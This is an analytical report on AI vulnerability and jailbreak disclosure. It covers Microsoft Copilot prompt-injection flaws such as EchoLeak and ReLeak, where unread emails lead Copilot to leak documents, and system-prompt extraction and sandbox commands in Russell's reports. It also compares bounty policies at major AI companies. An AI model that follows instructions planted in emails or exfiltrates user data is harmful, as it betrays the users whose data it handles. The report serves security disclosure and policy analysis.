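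The severity rating therefore affects who finds out about a flaw as well as how much the finder earns. Microsoft promised CVEs only for critical cloud flaws, so it can fix a cloud flaw that it rates Important without telling customers and still keep its promise. Content issues get no severity rating, so the promise doesn't cover them either.

In 2025 Microsoft faced a complaint that it had fixed a flaw in Copilot's audit log, an organisation's record of how people use the assistant, without notifying customers. Its 2024 promise would have allowed this if MSRC rated the flaw below Critical. The CVE rule that Olson cited is less favourable to Microsoft. If a flaw leaves gaps in a log, fixing the software does not restore the missing entries. Customers may then need to reassess what they concluded from the log about past events, and under the rule, vulnerabilities that require such an assessment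 should be disclosed.

The advisory for CVE-2026-42895 is typical of the newer kind. Microsoft wrote that it had fully mitigated the vulnerability, that users did not need to do anything, and that the "purpose of this CVE is to provide further transparency". It named the product, the general type of weakness and the finder, Ofek Levin of the company Enclave, and reported no known exploitation. That covers much of what CISA recommends. But the advisory does not include the date of Levin's report or of the fix, so customers cannot tell how long they were exposed.

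Advisories like this have become fairly common. Microsoft published three for critical Copilot flaws on 7 May 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data*, and again told customers that they didn't need to do anything. The public record for one of them, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 11 February, 85 days before publication. This is only weak evidence of how long Microsoft had known about the flaw, because companies can reserve numbers before they have flaws to assign them to.

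### How long Microsoft took to fix Copilot

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An attacker could send an email that caused Copilot to leak internal documents, even if the recipient never opened it or clicked anything. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* gives it a critical CVSS score of 9.3. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

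In January 2026, Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack that affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how one click on a genuine Microsoft link let an attacker take the victim's data. The theft could continue after the victim closed the chat. Organisations using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt*.

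On 3 December 2026, the EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, announced three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) calls all three "zero-click", although the victim still had to ask Copilot a question. An ordinary work question was enough to make Copilot read an email from the attacker that the victim hadn't opened.

| Flaw | Victim's part | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix |
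|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ordinary use of Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 |
| Reprompt | One click | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Ordinary use of Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Ordinary use of Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Ordinary use of Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 |

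The ranges reflect imprecise dates. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* gives only the month of Aim's report, and techwormom.pages.dev gives only the month of the fix. Red Hot Cyber gives exact dates for Reprompt. For ReLeak, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the period in which Cato sent its three reports, but not the day of each.

Of these five fixes, only the one for CVE-2026-78501 could have met CERT/CC's default deadline of 45 days. Some of the delay may be reasonable, because Microsoft has to block an attack without breaking a product that needs to read email. But the usual argument for a long embargo, that customers need time to install the patch, does not apply to Copilot.

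Cato knew of no affected customers when it published, but its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in making this complaint, but the details give it some support. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one of the three attacks sent data out by a route similar to one Varonis had used in SearchLeak, the chain of weaknesses Varonis disclosed in June 2026. Unlike SearchLeak, the new attack did not need a click. Either Microsoft did not do the thorough search for similar mistakes that CISA advises, or its first repair was too narrow.

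UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* similarly argued that the SearchLeak fix left the root problem in place. Judging flaws by their outcome predictably leads to this. Each report shows MSRC one route for data to leave, and Microsoft closes it. But Copilot still tends to follow planted instructions, and attackers get new routes to try as Microsoft lets it create files and run code.

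stack.watch's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists Microsoft's advisory for CVE-2026-78501, one of the three ReLeak flaws, as published on 17 September, the day of the fix. Microsoft rated that flaw Critical, and its CVSS score later rose from 7.4 to 8.6. The records for the other two were still blank on 3 December, 22 and 18 days after their fixes, so customers first learned of them from Cato. Both flaws allowed theft without a click, which makes them Critical under Microsoft's classification, so each should lead to a published CVE. Microsoft had assigned CVE numbers to both, but its 2024 promise sets no deadline for filling in the details.

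The ratings do not always follow the published classification. Varonis disclosed another Copilot Personal flaw, CoSnitch, on 18 August 2026. Alger (2026) describes it in *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* as one-click data theft. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) explains that SearchLeak also needed a click. Under the classification, both should have been rated Important, but Microsoft rated them Critical. MSRC may have considered how easy the attacks were, which the classification allows. It is hard to know whether Microsoft normally rates one-click flaws this high, because it has not promised to publish those it rates Important.

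Microsoft's CoSnitch advisory, published on the day Varonis went public, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8 and requires no action from customers. It credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel, who works at Microsoft. If the three found the flaw independently, an attacker could probably have found it too while Microsoft was fixing it.

### The dispute over John Russell's reports

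The security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, and Microsoft closed all four cases. According to the site HackingPassion, Microsoft's reason was that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". The site dates Russell's disclosure to a week before the Reprompt fix, which would be early January 2026.

Russell had got Copilot to reveal its system prompt, by asking it directly and through planted text. He had also got it to accept file types it normally rejects, and had run commands inside the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code. According to TecnetOne, a technology vendor that summarised the dispute, Microsoft replied that none of this crossed a defined security boundary. The effects stayed within the user's own session, and Russell had not gained extra privileges or access to anyone else's data.

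Some experts supported Microsoft, arguing that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data and that this behaviour is therefore a known limitation, not a flaw in one product. Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, which suggests that developers can do something about the problem. But this does not answer Microsoft's main point, because a company can have weaker filters than its competitor without putting any customer's data at risk.

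OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, takes a position between the two on system prompts. It does not consider a leaked prompt a vulnerability in itself, but sees a real risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the developer relies on it to enforce security. Microsoft's current classification excludes all leaked prompts. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the prompt Russell extracted was sensitive, so his report would probably have failed OWASP's test too. A researcher who found a password in a system prompt would have a much better case, but MSRC would have to make an exception to its classification to accept the report.

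Microsoft's decision on the Linux environment depended on the isolation working. Running commands there is harmless to other people as long as nothing can get out, and Microsoft had promised in its documentation that such environments allowed no network traffic in or out. About eight months later, Cato's researchers exploited CVE-2026-78501, the flaw that Microsoft rated Critical, to make Copilot's code-running tool send confidential data directly to an outside server. Russell had not shown any such escape, so the later finding does not prove that Microsoft was wrong to close his case. But his report looks more useful than "does not qualify" suggests, because he had pointed to a part of Copilot where a single failed barrier would expose customers' data.

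## Where can a jailbreak be reported at the other large developers?

Microsoft accepts jailbreak reports through the same portal as security reports, but doesn't give jailbreaks a severity rating. Most of its competitors use a separate channel for jailbreaks, such as an email address, a feedback button, or a bounty programme whose participants must apply to join and agree to secrecy. Many smaller AI companies have no channel for reports of any kind.

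### What 264 AI companies put in writing

Piao and colleagues made the best measurement of the whole industry. They identified 264 distinct companies from product lists in nine AI-related categories by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, in search results, on bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files, which are standard files that list where to send vulnerability reports. They found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies, or 36%.

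The other 168 companies had at least a contact address, and 48 of them (18% of the full sample) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided these 48 companies' text about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by subject, such as which flaws qualify for a reward. As a check, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, at 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

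The scope percentages quoted earlier come from small numbers of cases. Companies accepted jailbreaks in three of the 11 cases where these policies mentioned them (27%), and prompt injection in 10 of 14 (71%). If one more company had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the jailbreak figure would have been 36%.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles:

- 46 companies clarify how they treat AI flaws.
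- 115 accept reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- 103 are "restrictive", meaning that they refuse AI reports or have no channel.

A company can clarify its position and still exclude jailbreaks, as Google, one of the 46, does. OpenAI is also among the 46, and the researchers describe it as a "back channel" company because it took AI issues only outside its bounty and without a reward. A policy that never mentions AI is not a refusal. The company behind the coding assistant Cursor has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, even though its policy does not mention such flaws. Only seven of the 103 restrictive companies expressly refuse AI reports, while the other 96 offer nowhere to send one.

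Companies wrote most of their AI rules after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Tripadvisor was the first in the sample to mention AI, in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes work-management software, began accepting reports of prompt injection unusually early, in 2020. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 by August, when the data end. Microsoft made the most changes, largely to its rewards.

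Policies that mention AI are also more likely to include a safe harbour (about 67%, compared with 18% of the rest) and some commitment about response times (65%, compared with 31%). This is probably because companies with mature security teams tend to do all three. These commitments help jailbreakers less than one might expect from the figures, because a company can make them in a policy that excludes jailbreaks.

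Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The incident figures come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so they probably overstate the share of failures that interest journalists.

Written policies cannot show how a company handles actual reports. A company could promise a reply within three days and take three months, or exclude jailbreaks and still fix a serious one overnight. Piao and colleagues could not see internal decisions, and ten of the companies ran private programmes whose scope was not visible to outsiders. Several of the large developers have changed their rules since August 2025.

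### OpenAI

OpenAI has separate arrangements for reporting security flaws, AI agents that harm their users, and jailbreaks about biology. Its paid programmes don't cover most other jailbreaks.

OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE assignment policy and asks people to report them through "dedicated channels". Its security bounty rules also direct jailbreaks to a separate form, unless they have a security effect that OpenAI can verify. The CVE policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. For these flaws, but not for jailbreaks, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It asks reporters to keep the details private while it works on a fix, then coordinates a publication date with them and credits those who want credit.

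Even when OpenAI accepts a report of a flaw, the public may never hear about it. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVEs for problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. Microsoft, by contrast, has promised CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty for problems that may not qualify as security flaws. It covers prompt injections that make a user's AI agent leak data or do something harmful, answers that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans. A prompt injection has to work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some attacks that would be worth an attacker's time. For example, an injection that works on 10% of recipients would expose about 100 mailboxes if emailed to 1,000 people.

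Jailbreaks are out of scope for this programme too, though OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. SecurityWeek reports that the programme runs on Bugcrowd under the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions.

OpenAI's programme does not seem to have paid out much. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewarded reports and a recent average payment of $250, which is the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be judging reports harshly. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted and rejected.

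OpenAI actively looks for biology jailbreaks, but only in short campaigns. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited specialists to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes a later campaign for GPT-5.5. It ran from 23 April to 22 June 2026 and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get through five questions.

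Participants in the GPT-5.5 campaign needed an invitation or a successful application, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Someone who found the same jailbreak on 23 June would have missed the campaign, and the safety bounty would normally have excluded it. That person would have been free to publish it, but a responsible researcher wants to avoid publishing a working jailbreak about biological weapons.

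### Anthropic

Anthropic gives people who report ordinary security flaws much more freedom than people who join its jailbreak bounty.

Until 7 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran a vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne. The programme excluded adversarial testing of the company's models and complaints about what the models said, but Anthropic welcomed jailbreak reports at a separate email address. It promised to acknowledge submissions within three business days and not to pursue legal action against people who followed the rules in good faith. It supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to wait for written notice so that it could coordinate the timing. People who found a flaw in several companies' products could report it to all of them, and Anthropic wrote that it would "never attempt to restrict such disclosures".

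Someone who emailed a jailbreak could not count on the legal promise, because Anthropic had written it for people researching vulnerabilities within the policy, which excluded model testing. HackerOne's record of the programme shows the platform's standard safe harbour as applying, but the entry for an AI safe harbour is blank.

Anthropic has since closed that programme and told people to send all reports to its security bounty. The closing notice does not mention the jailbreak address, so it is unclear whether anyone still reads messages sent there. Under the security bounty, Anthropic rewards only reports detailed enough for staff to reproduce the problem.

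The jailbreak bounty is a separate, private programme, also on HackerOne. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the filters guarding against harmful biological questions, according to the Future of Life Institute. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* lists the maximum as $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic also opened a public form for universal jailbreaks. It offered no payment for jailbreaks submitted this way, but said it would contact the submitter within seven days if a submission succeeded.

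Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts applications on a rolling basis, so applicants don't face closing dates as they do at OpenAI. But every participant must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid them to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent.

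This matters most for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Under the old disclosure programme, Anthropic encouraged people to warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether someone who has signed the bounty agreement may do so. Bounty participants, who are the most likely to find such jailbreaks, could therefore be the least free to report them to the other companies affected. Anthropic has been more open about cyberattacks, and in 2026 it started a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model.

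### Google

Google has the most permissive publication rules of these companies and one of the least useful channels for jailbreaks.

Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000 and is open to almost anyone. The top category is "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets a Google AI product to do something harmful in a user's account. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Google also pays for reports of attacks that leak private data, steal a model's parameters or plant instructions in another person's account, for example through a calendar invitation. It does not pay for reports that a model can be made to produce forbidden content. A separate bounty covers flaws in Google's cloud products, including its Vertex AI service for developers.

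Google promises to "respond promptly" and to fix bugs in "a sensible timeframe", wording that the Future of Life Institute fairly calls vague. Reporters decide when to publish, but Google expects advance notice even if it did not pay for the report or fix the problem. Brown and Jaycox (2024) describe the company's position as "we buy bugs, not silence" in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A reporter who publishes before Google has had time to fix the bug can lose the reward.

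Brown and Jaycox, who work at Google, report that the company received more than 140 reports and paid out over $50,000 in its first year of offering bounties for flaws in generative AI. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties, so Google seems to treat accepted AI reports much like ordinary ones. Brown and Jaycox said that Google planned to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks, but they gave no figures for what happens to jailbreaks that people report through the feedback buttons in its products.

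Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting routes in Google's products. A user can click a thumbs-down button and label the answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but they found no acknowledgement and no way to follow up. A user can also file a legal complaint explaining why the answer is unlawful in their country, though Google states on the form that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither route lets the user describe the jailbreak method, so Google would learn about one bad answer but not how to produce others like it.

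Microsoft also asks testers to click thumbs-down, but only to link a conversation to a full report in its portal. Google could do the same without paying for jailbreaks.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, which Brown and Jaycox say allows journalists, academics and security researchers to report problems through the feedback buttons. This addresses the complaint that testing for jailbreaks breaks the usage rules, but it gives researchers less protection than a promise not to sue would.

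### Meta, SpaceXAI and Amazon

Meta's bounty for its AI products pays $500 to $30,000 for privacy and security problems, such as recovering training data from a model's answers. Researchers must give Meta reasonable time to investigate before they publish, and its safe harbour protects them only if they act in good faith and comply fully with the terms. The Future of Life Institute lists an email address for sending Llama reports to Meta but mentions no promise of a reply.

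Meta probably doesn't accept jailbreak reports, but published accounts conflict. The Future of Life Institute's detailed evidence in the same index describes only privacy and security issues, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Meta excludes jailbreaks. However, the institute's summary credits Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", which suggests that a jailbreak about weapons would qualify. A researcher with a dangerous jailbreak would do well to ask Meta first.

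SpaceXAI directs reports about model behaviour to a safety email address. Its HackerOne bounty covers only conventional security flaws, and typically pays from $100 for minor ones to $20,000 for the worst. Bounty reporters must keep their findings confidential until the company closes the report. Staff usually assess a bounty report within about a day and resolve it within about three weeks, according to May 2025 figures in the Future of Life Institute's index.

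Less is known about Amazon. Piao and colleagues place it among 29 "integrationist" companies, which add AI products or AI flaws to an existing policy without creating a separate programme or giving much guidance. They found that Amazon gave considerable attention to model theft and to inputs altered to fool a model. Amazon's policy also mentions content "susceptible to solicitation and social engineering", which could describe the result of a jailbreak. Piao and colleagues do not record whether Amazon accepts reports about such content.

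### What happened when people tested the channels

By early 2024, many AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the British and American governments, including one to provide ways to report weaknesses in their models. That February, a reviewer writing in a personal capacity assessed the companies' performance by reading their policies and sending test reports. The reviewer gave each of sixteen developers a score out of 20, counting Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, separately.

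Google scored 20, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 18, Meta 14, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12 and Amazon 6. The review did not include SpaceXAI. The standard was not demanding, since a company could earn 17 points by listing a contact address and answering messages sent to it, but only four developers scored higher. The reviewer found a press contact for every company within minutes, including those with low scores.

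These scores are now mostly of historical interest. They also cover more than jailbreaks, because the reviewer combined ordinary security flaws with "model vulnerabilities", which included jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias and poor performance. Google got full marks even though its bounty excluded jailbreaks. Companies did much better on ordinary security than on model vulnerabilities, and those that handled both through one process scored higher. Microsoft has since moved towards a single process, while OpenAI and SpaceXAI still send jailbreak reports elsewhere.

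Barton-Cooper's message to SpaceXAI in October 2025 is a more direct test. He sent evidence concerning a chemical weapon to the address that the company's bounty rules give for model problems, and received only an automated reply. It is hard to see how he could have chosen a better route or a more serious subject. By the company's own figures, a report of an ordinary website flaw would probably have reached a member of staff within about a day.

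This was one message to one company, but the outcome is consistent with what Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe elsewhere. They say they have had to approach personal contacts at AI companies to get attention for their findings. People without such contacts can expect to do worse than Gleave's testing organisation, which finds that companies listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee to act.

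This evidence is not enough to rank the companies' current channels. A fair comparison would require sending equally serious jailbreaks to every company at about the same time and recording the replies. The 2024 reviewer did roughly this with much milder material.

### What the Future of Life Institute's grades measure

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies, not including Microsoft or Amazon. In the Risk Assessment category, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI an F.

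Bug bounties are one of six indicators in Risk Assessment. The other five cover how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders take part or review the results. The experts could weigh the six as they liked, and the Future of Life Institute does not publish their individual grades. A company could therefore earn a C+ for thorough testing even if it ignored jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind received the same grade as Anthropic, although Google pays nothing for jailbreaks and Anthropic pays up to $35,000.

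Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Risk Assessment grades in their argument about disclosure, shortly after saying that the index explored each company's approach to it. A reader could easily mistake the grades for disclosure grades. The index's descriptions of each company's bounty are much more useful for judging disclosure.

The Future of Life Institute also relies mainly on public documents and a survey of the companies, and it cannot verify what the companies report. SpaceXAI did not return the survey. The institute's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5 and opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks.

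In the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic was the only one of seven companies that paid for reports of universal jailbreaks. By the following summer, OpenAI was also paying for them. Google still excluded jailbreaks, and neither Meta nor SpaceXAI had clearly begun to pay for them.

### The channels compared

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets dangerous answers about biology from every large company's chatbot. She could fill in a form for OpenAI, unless a campaign was open. She could also apply to join Anthropic's private bounty, click thumbs-down in Google's product and email SpaceXAI. She would have to ask Meta and Amazon where to send it. She would be wise to contact Anthropic last, because after signing its agreement she might not be free to tell the others.

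In the table, "not known" means that the published accounts do not settle the point.

| Company | What its bounties accept | Where other jailbreaks go | Reply promised | May the reporter publish? | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws; harm by AI agents; universal biology jailbreaks during campaigns | A separate form | Within three business days for security flaws (a target); not known for jailbreaks | Security flaws: after a fix, on an agreed date. Biology campaign: covered by a non-disclosure agreement | None in the CVE policy; not known for jailbreaks |
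| Anthropic | Security flaws; universal biology jailbreaks, by application; cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | An email address until May 2026; not known since | Within three business days under the old programme; not known since | Old programme: yes, with coordinated timing. Biology bounty: only with consent | Yes for security research under the old programme; unclear for jailbreaks |
| Google | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft and similar flaws | Feedback buttons or a legal complaint form | "Promptly" for bounty reports; none for feedback | Yes, with advance notice | Not known; the usage policy has an exception for research |
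| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | Not clear; there is an email address for Llama reports | Not known | Yes, after a reasonable time | Yes, for good-faith research that follows the terms; unclear for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws | A safety email address | Usually assessed in about a day for security flaws; none known for jailbreaks | Security flaws: after the company closes the report. Jailbreaks: not known | Not known |
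| Amazon | Some AI flaws, under its general policy | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

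## Why do companies exclude jailbreaks or say nothing about them?

A company can turn away a jailbreak report by excluding jailbreaks from its bounty, leaving the reporter's message unanswered, or saying nothing in public. Companies and their critics give six main reasons for these decisions, and a reason that supports one decision often doesn't support the others. Companies have stated some of these reasons openly, while critics have inferred the ones about lawsuits and reputation.

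| Reason | Who gives it | Supports excluding jailbreaks from a bounty? | Supports not replying to the reporter? | Supports public silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single patch fixes a jailbreak | Google and OpenAI | Partly | No | No |
| Results vary from run to run | Google; Meta, about AI flaws in general | Partly | No | Only while staff are testing |
| There are too many reports | Google, about open-source software; for jailbreaks it cites duplicates | Yes, if the bounty pays for each one | Only a slow or automated reply | No |
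| Detail helps attackers | Companies, through their embargo rules; critics agree | No | No | Only withholding the method |
| A record could help someone sue | Legal scholars and critics infer it | No | Could explain it, but doesn't justify it | Could explain vague wording |
| Admitting a jailbreak looks bad | Critics infer it | No | Could explain it, but doesn't justify it | Could explain it, but doesn't justify it |

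### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability at all?

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors give for excluding AI flaws. The most common, cited by eight vendors, was a lack of demonstrable impact. It is not among the six because it concerns the definition of a vulnerability. Seven vendors said the supposed attack was expected model behavior, five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and only two said a patch was impossible. The counts cover AI flaws of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to what vendors think about jailbreaks.

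Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks from its first AI bounty rules, saying that they produce bad content "in your own session". Brown and Jaycox later explained that this makes the effect on users hard to assess, but wrote that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

Piao and colleagues offer a good argument for the companies' side. Nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting spelling in an abusive letter. On this view, people expect more harm prevention from a chatbot than from older software, but AI has not created a new kind of security flaw.

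But AI developers encouraged that expectation by training their models to refuse certain requests and building filters to catch what the training misses. A person who gets past both has defeated a control that the company installed, whereas a spell-checker has no such control. Google's test also leaves out victims outside the chat session, which is where the victims of a weapon would be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks.

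This reply is strong for a jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions for a weapon, but weak for one that makes a homework tutor give away the answers. So it supports treating some jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, as Transluce does, but not all of them.

### Fixing, reproducing and paying for jailbreaks

OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote. Google's position is similar. According to Brown and Jaycox, a model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and fully mitigating them may be infeasible. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* describes the remedy as "long-term, model-wide safety training". An engineer can fix an ordinary bug by changing some code, then check that the attack has stopped working. A model learns its refusals from training,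 so there is no faulty line to correct, and training it against one trick may leave a reworded version working.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes have to take long. They write that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, though they give no figures. The two sides may be talking about different repairs. A company can add a filter for a known trick without retraining the model, and CERT/CC's notice on Time Bandit shows that OpenAI managed some kind of mitigation within about 45 days. Making a model resist tricks nobody has thought of yet is a research problem, and Google is probably right that it will take years.

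Research by one of the two authors gives each side some support. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Fixing one jailbreak in a model with that many achieves little, as Google would predict. But if the other two models held up better, developers can evidently do something about the problem.

The difficulty of a fix cannot be the only reason companies exclude jailbreaks. Prompt injection has no general fix either, yet companies still pay for reports of injections that steal data because of their impact. The decision to exclude jailbreaks therefore also depends on whose harm companies count.

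A more practical problem is that jailbreaks can be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox write that even a clear report with a video is sometimes not enough to reproduce one, because closely related models respond differently and Google keeps adjusting them. When an attempt fails, staff cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the jailbreak works "about once every hundred times".

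A jailbreak that rarely works is hard to reproduce. If it works once in 100 attempts, a tester who tries it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it work, and needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance. If it works half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance. A person typing prompts by hand would soon give up on a jailbreak that rarely works, but a company can automatically run a few hundred attempts on its own model. Unreliable results are therefore a fair reason to ask for better evidence and to set a minimum success rate, as OpenAI does for prompt injection, but a weak reason to refuse all jailbreaks, since some work nearly every time.

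Google has a better argument about payment, which is that duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify. It rewards the first person to report a bug, and two reports of the same coding error will point to the same code, but two jailbreaks can use the same idea in different words. The Ben-Gurion team, for example, built a more general version of a method that someone had posted on Reddit. A bounty panel would have to decide whether that version was new, and then do the same for every rewording of it. A company that paid for each variation might have to keep paying indefinitely. Anthropic limits the problem by paying only for new universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects.

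Google does not use this argument to discourage reports. When it launched its current AI bounty in October 2025, it said a reward programme was not "the right format" for content problems but encouraged people to report them through its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It prefers the feedback buttons because they record details such as the model version, which should make a result easier to reproduce. That is a sensible reason to have the buttons, but it doesn't explain why there is nowhere to describe the method.

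Refusing to pay for jailbreaks may also lead people to sell them on a black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that people may do this if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak.

### How many reports do companies receive?

Bounty programmes now receive far more reports, and AI writes many of them. Submissions to HackerOne, the platform that Anthropic and SpaceXAI use, rose 76% in the year to March 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026). The share that described real vulnerabilities stayed at 25%, so invalid reports must also have grown by about 76%.

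Microsoft paid over $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The year before, it paid $17 million to 344 researchers (Microsoft, 2025). Some of this growth came from Microsoft's decision to accept reports about more kinds of software. Average earnings per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. The totals leave out rejected reports, which would be a much better measure of wasted staff time.

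On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, blaming the volume of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The company had complained in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that did not exist, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

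Curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, has had a more encouraging experience. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He ended the bug bounty in February 2026 and returned to taking reports through HackerOne a month later, without paying for them. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to the curl blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost all the reporters were still using AI.

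Fewer than five of every 100 reports that curl received in 2025 described real vulnerabilities. It now receives about 200 reports over the same length of time, and roughly 31 of them describe real vulnerabilities. Of the other 169, more identify ordinary bugs than before. Maintainers have more to read than ever, but if they stopped reading, they would miss over six times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025. The end of payments may have driven away people who were sending junk for money, but AI tools also improved over the same months, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the change.

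None of these figures counts jailbreaks. The closest is Brown and Jaycox's count of reports in the first year of Google's AI bounty, which averages fewer than three a week. A single invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google could evidently handle those numbers when it decided to exclude jailbreaks. A public jailbreak bounty might attract many more reports today, since anyone who can type can attempt a jailbreak and have AI write up the result.

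The volume of reports is therefore a good reason to be careful about payment and to filter reports before staff read them, but it does not justify refusing every report written with AI. Bugcrowd thinks that would be "a big mistake" because some of the best researchers now use AI.

### Leaving the reporter without an answer

A company that receives thousands of reports may reply slowly or automatically, but that does little to excuse SpaceXAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report about a chemical weapon.

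Companies may say nothing about jailbreaks because they manage incoming reports badly. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers receive traditional bug reports and data scientists receive AI reports, and they recommend finding out which departments actually receive them. If the people who read a safety mailbox cannot change the model or its filters, a report can sit there without anyone having decided to ignore it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave relied on personal contacts, which fits this explanation.

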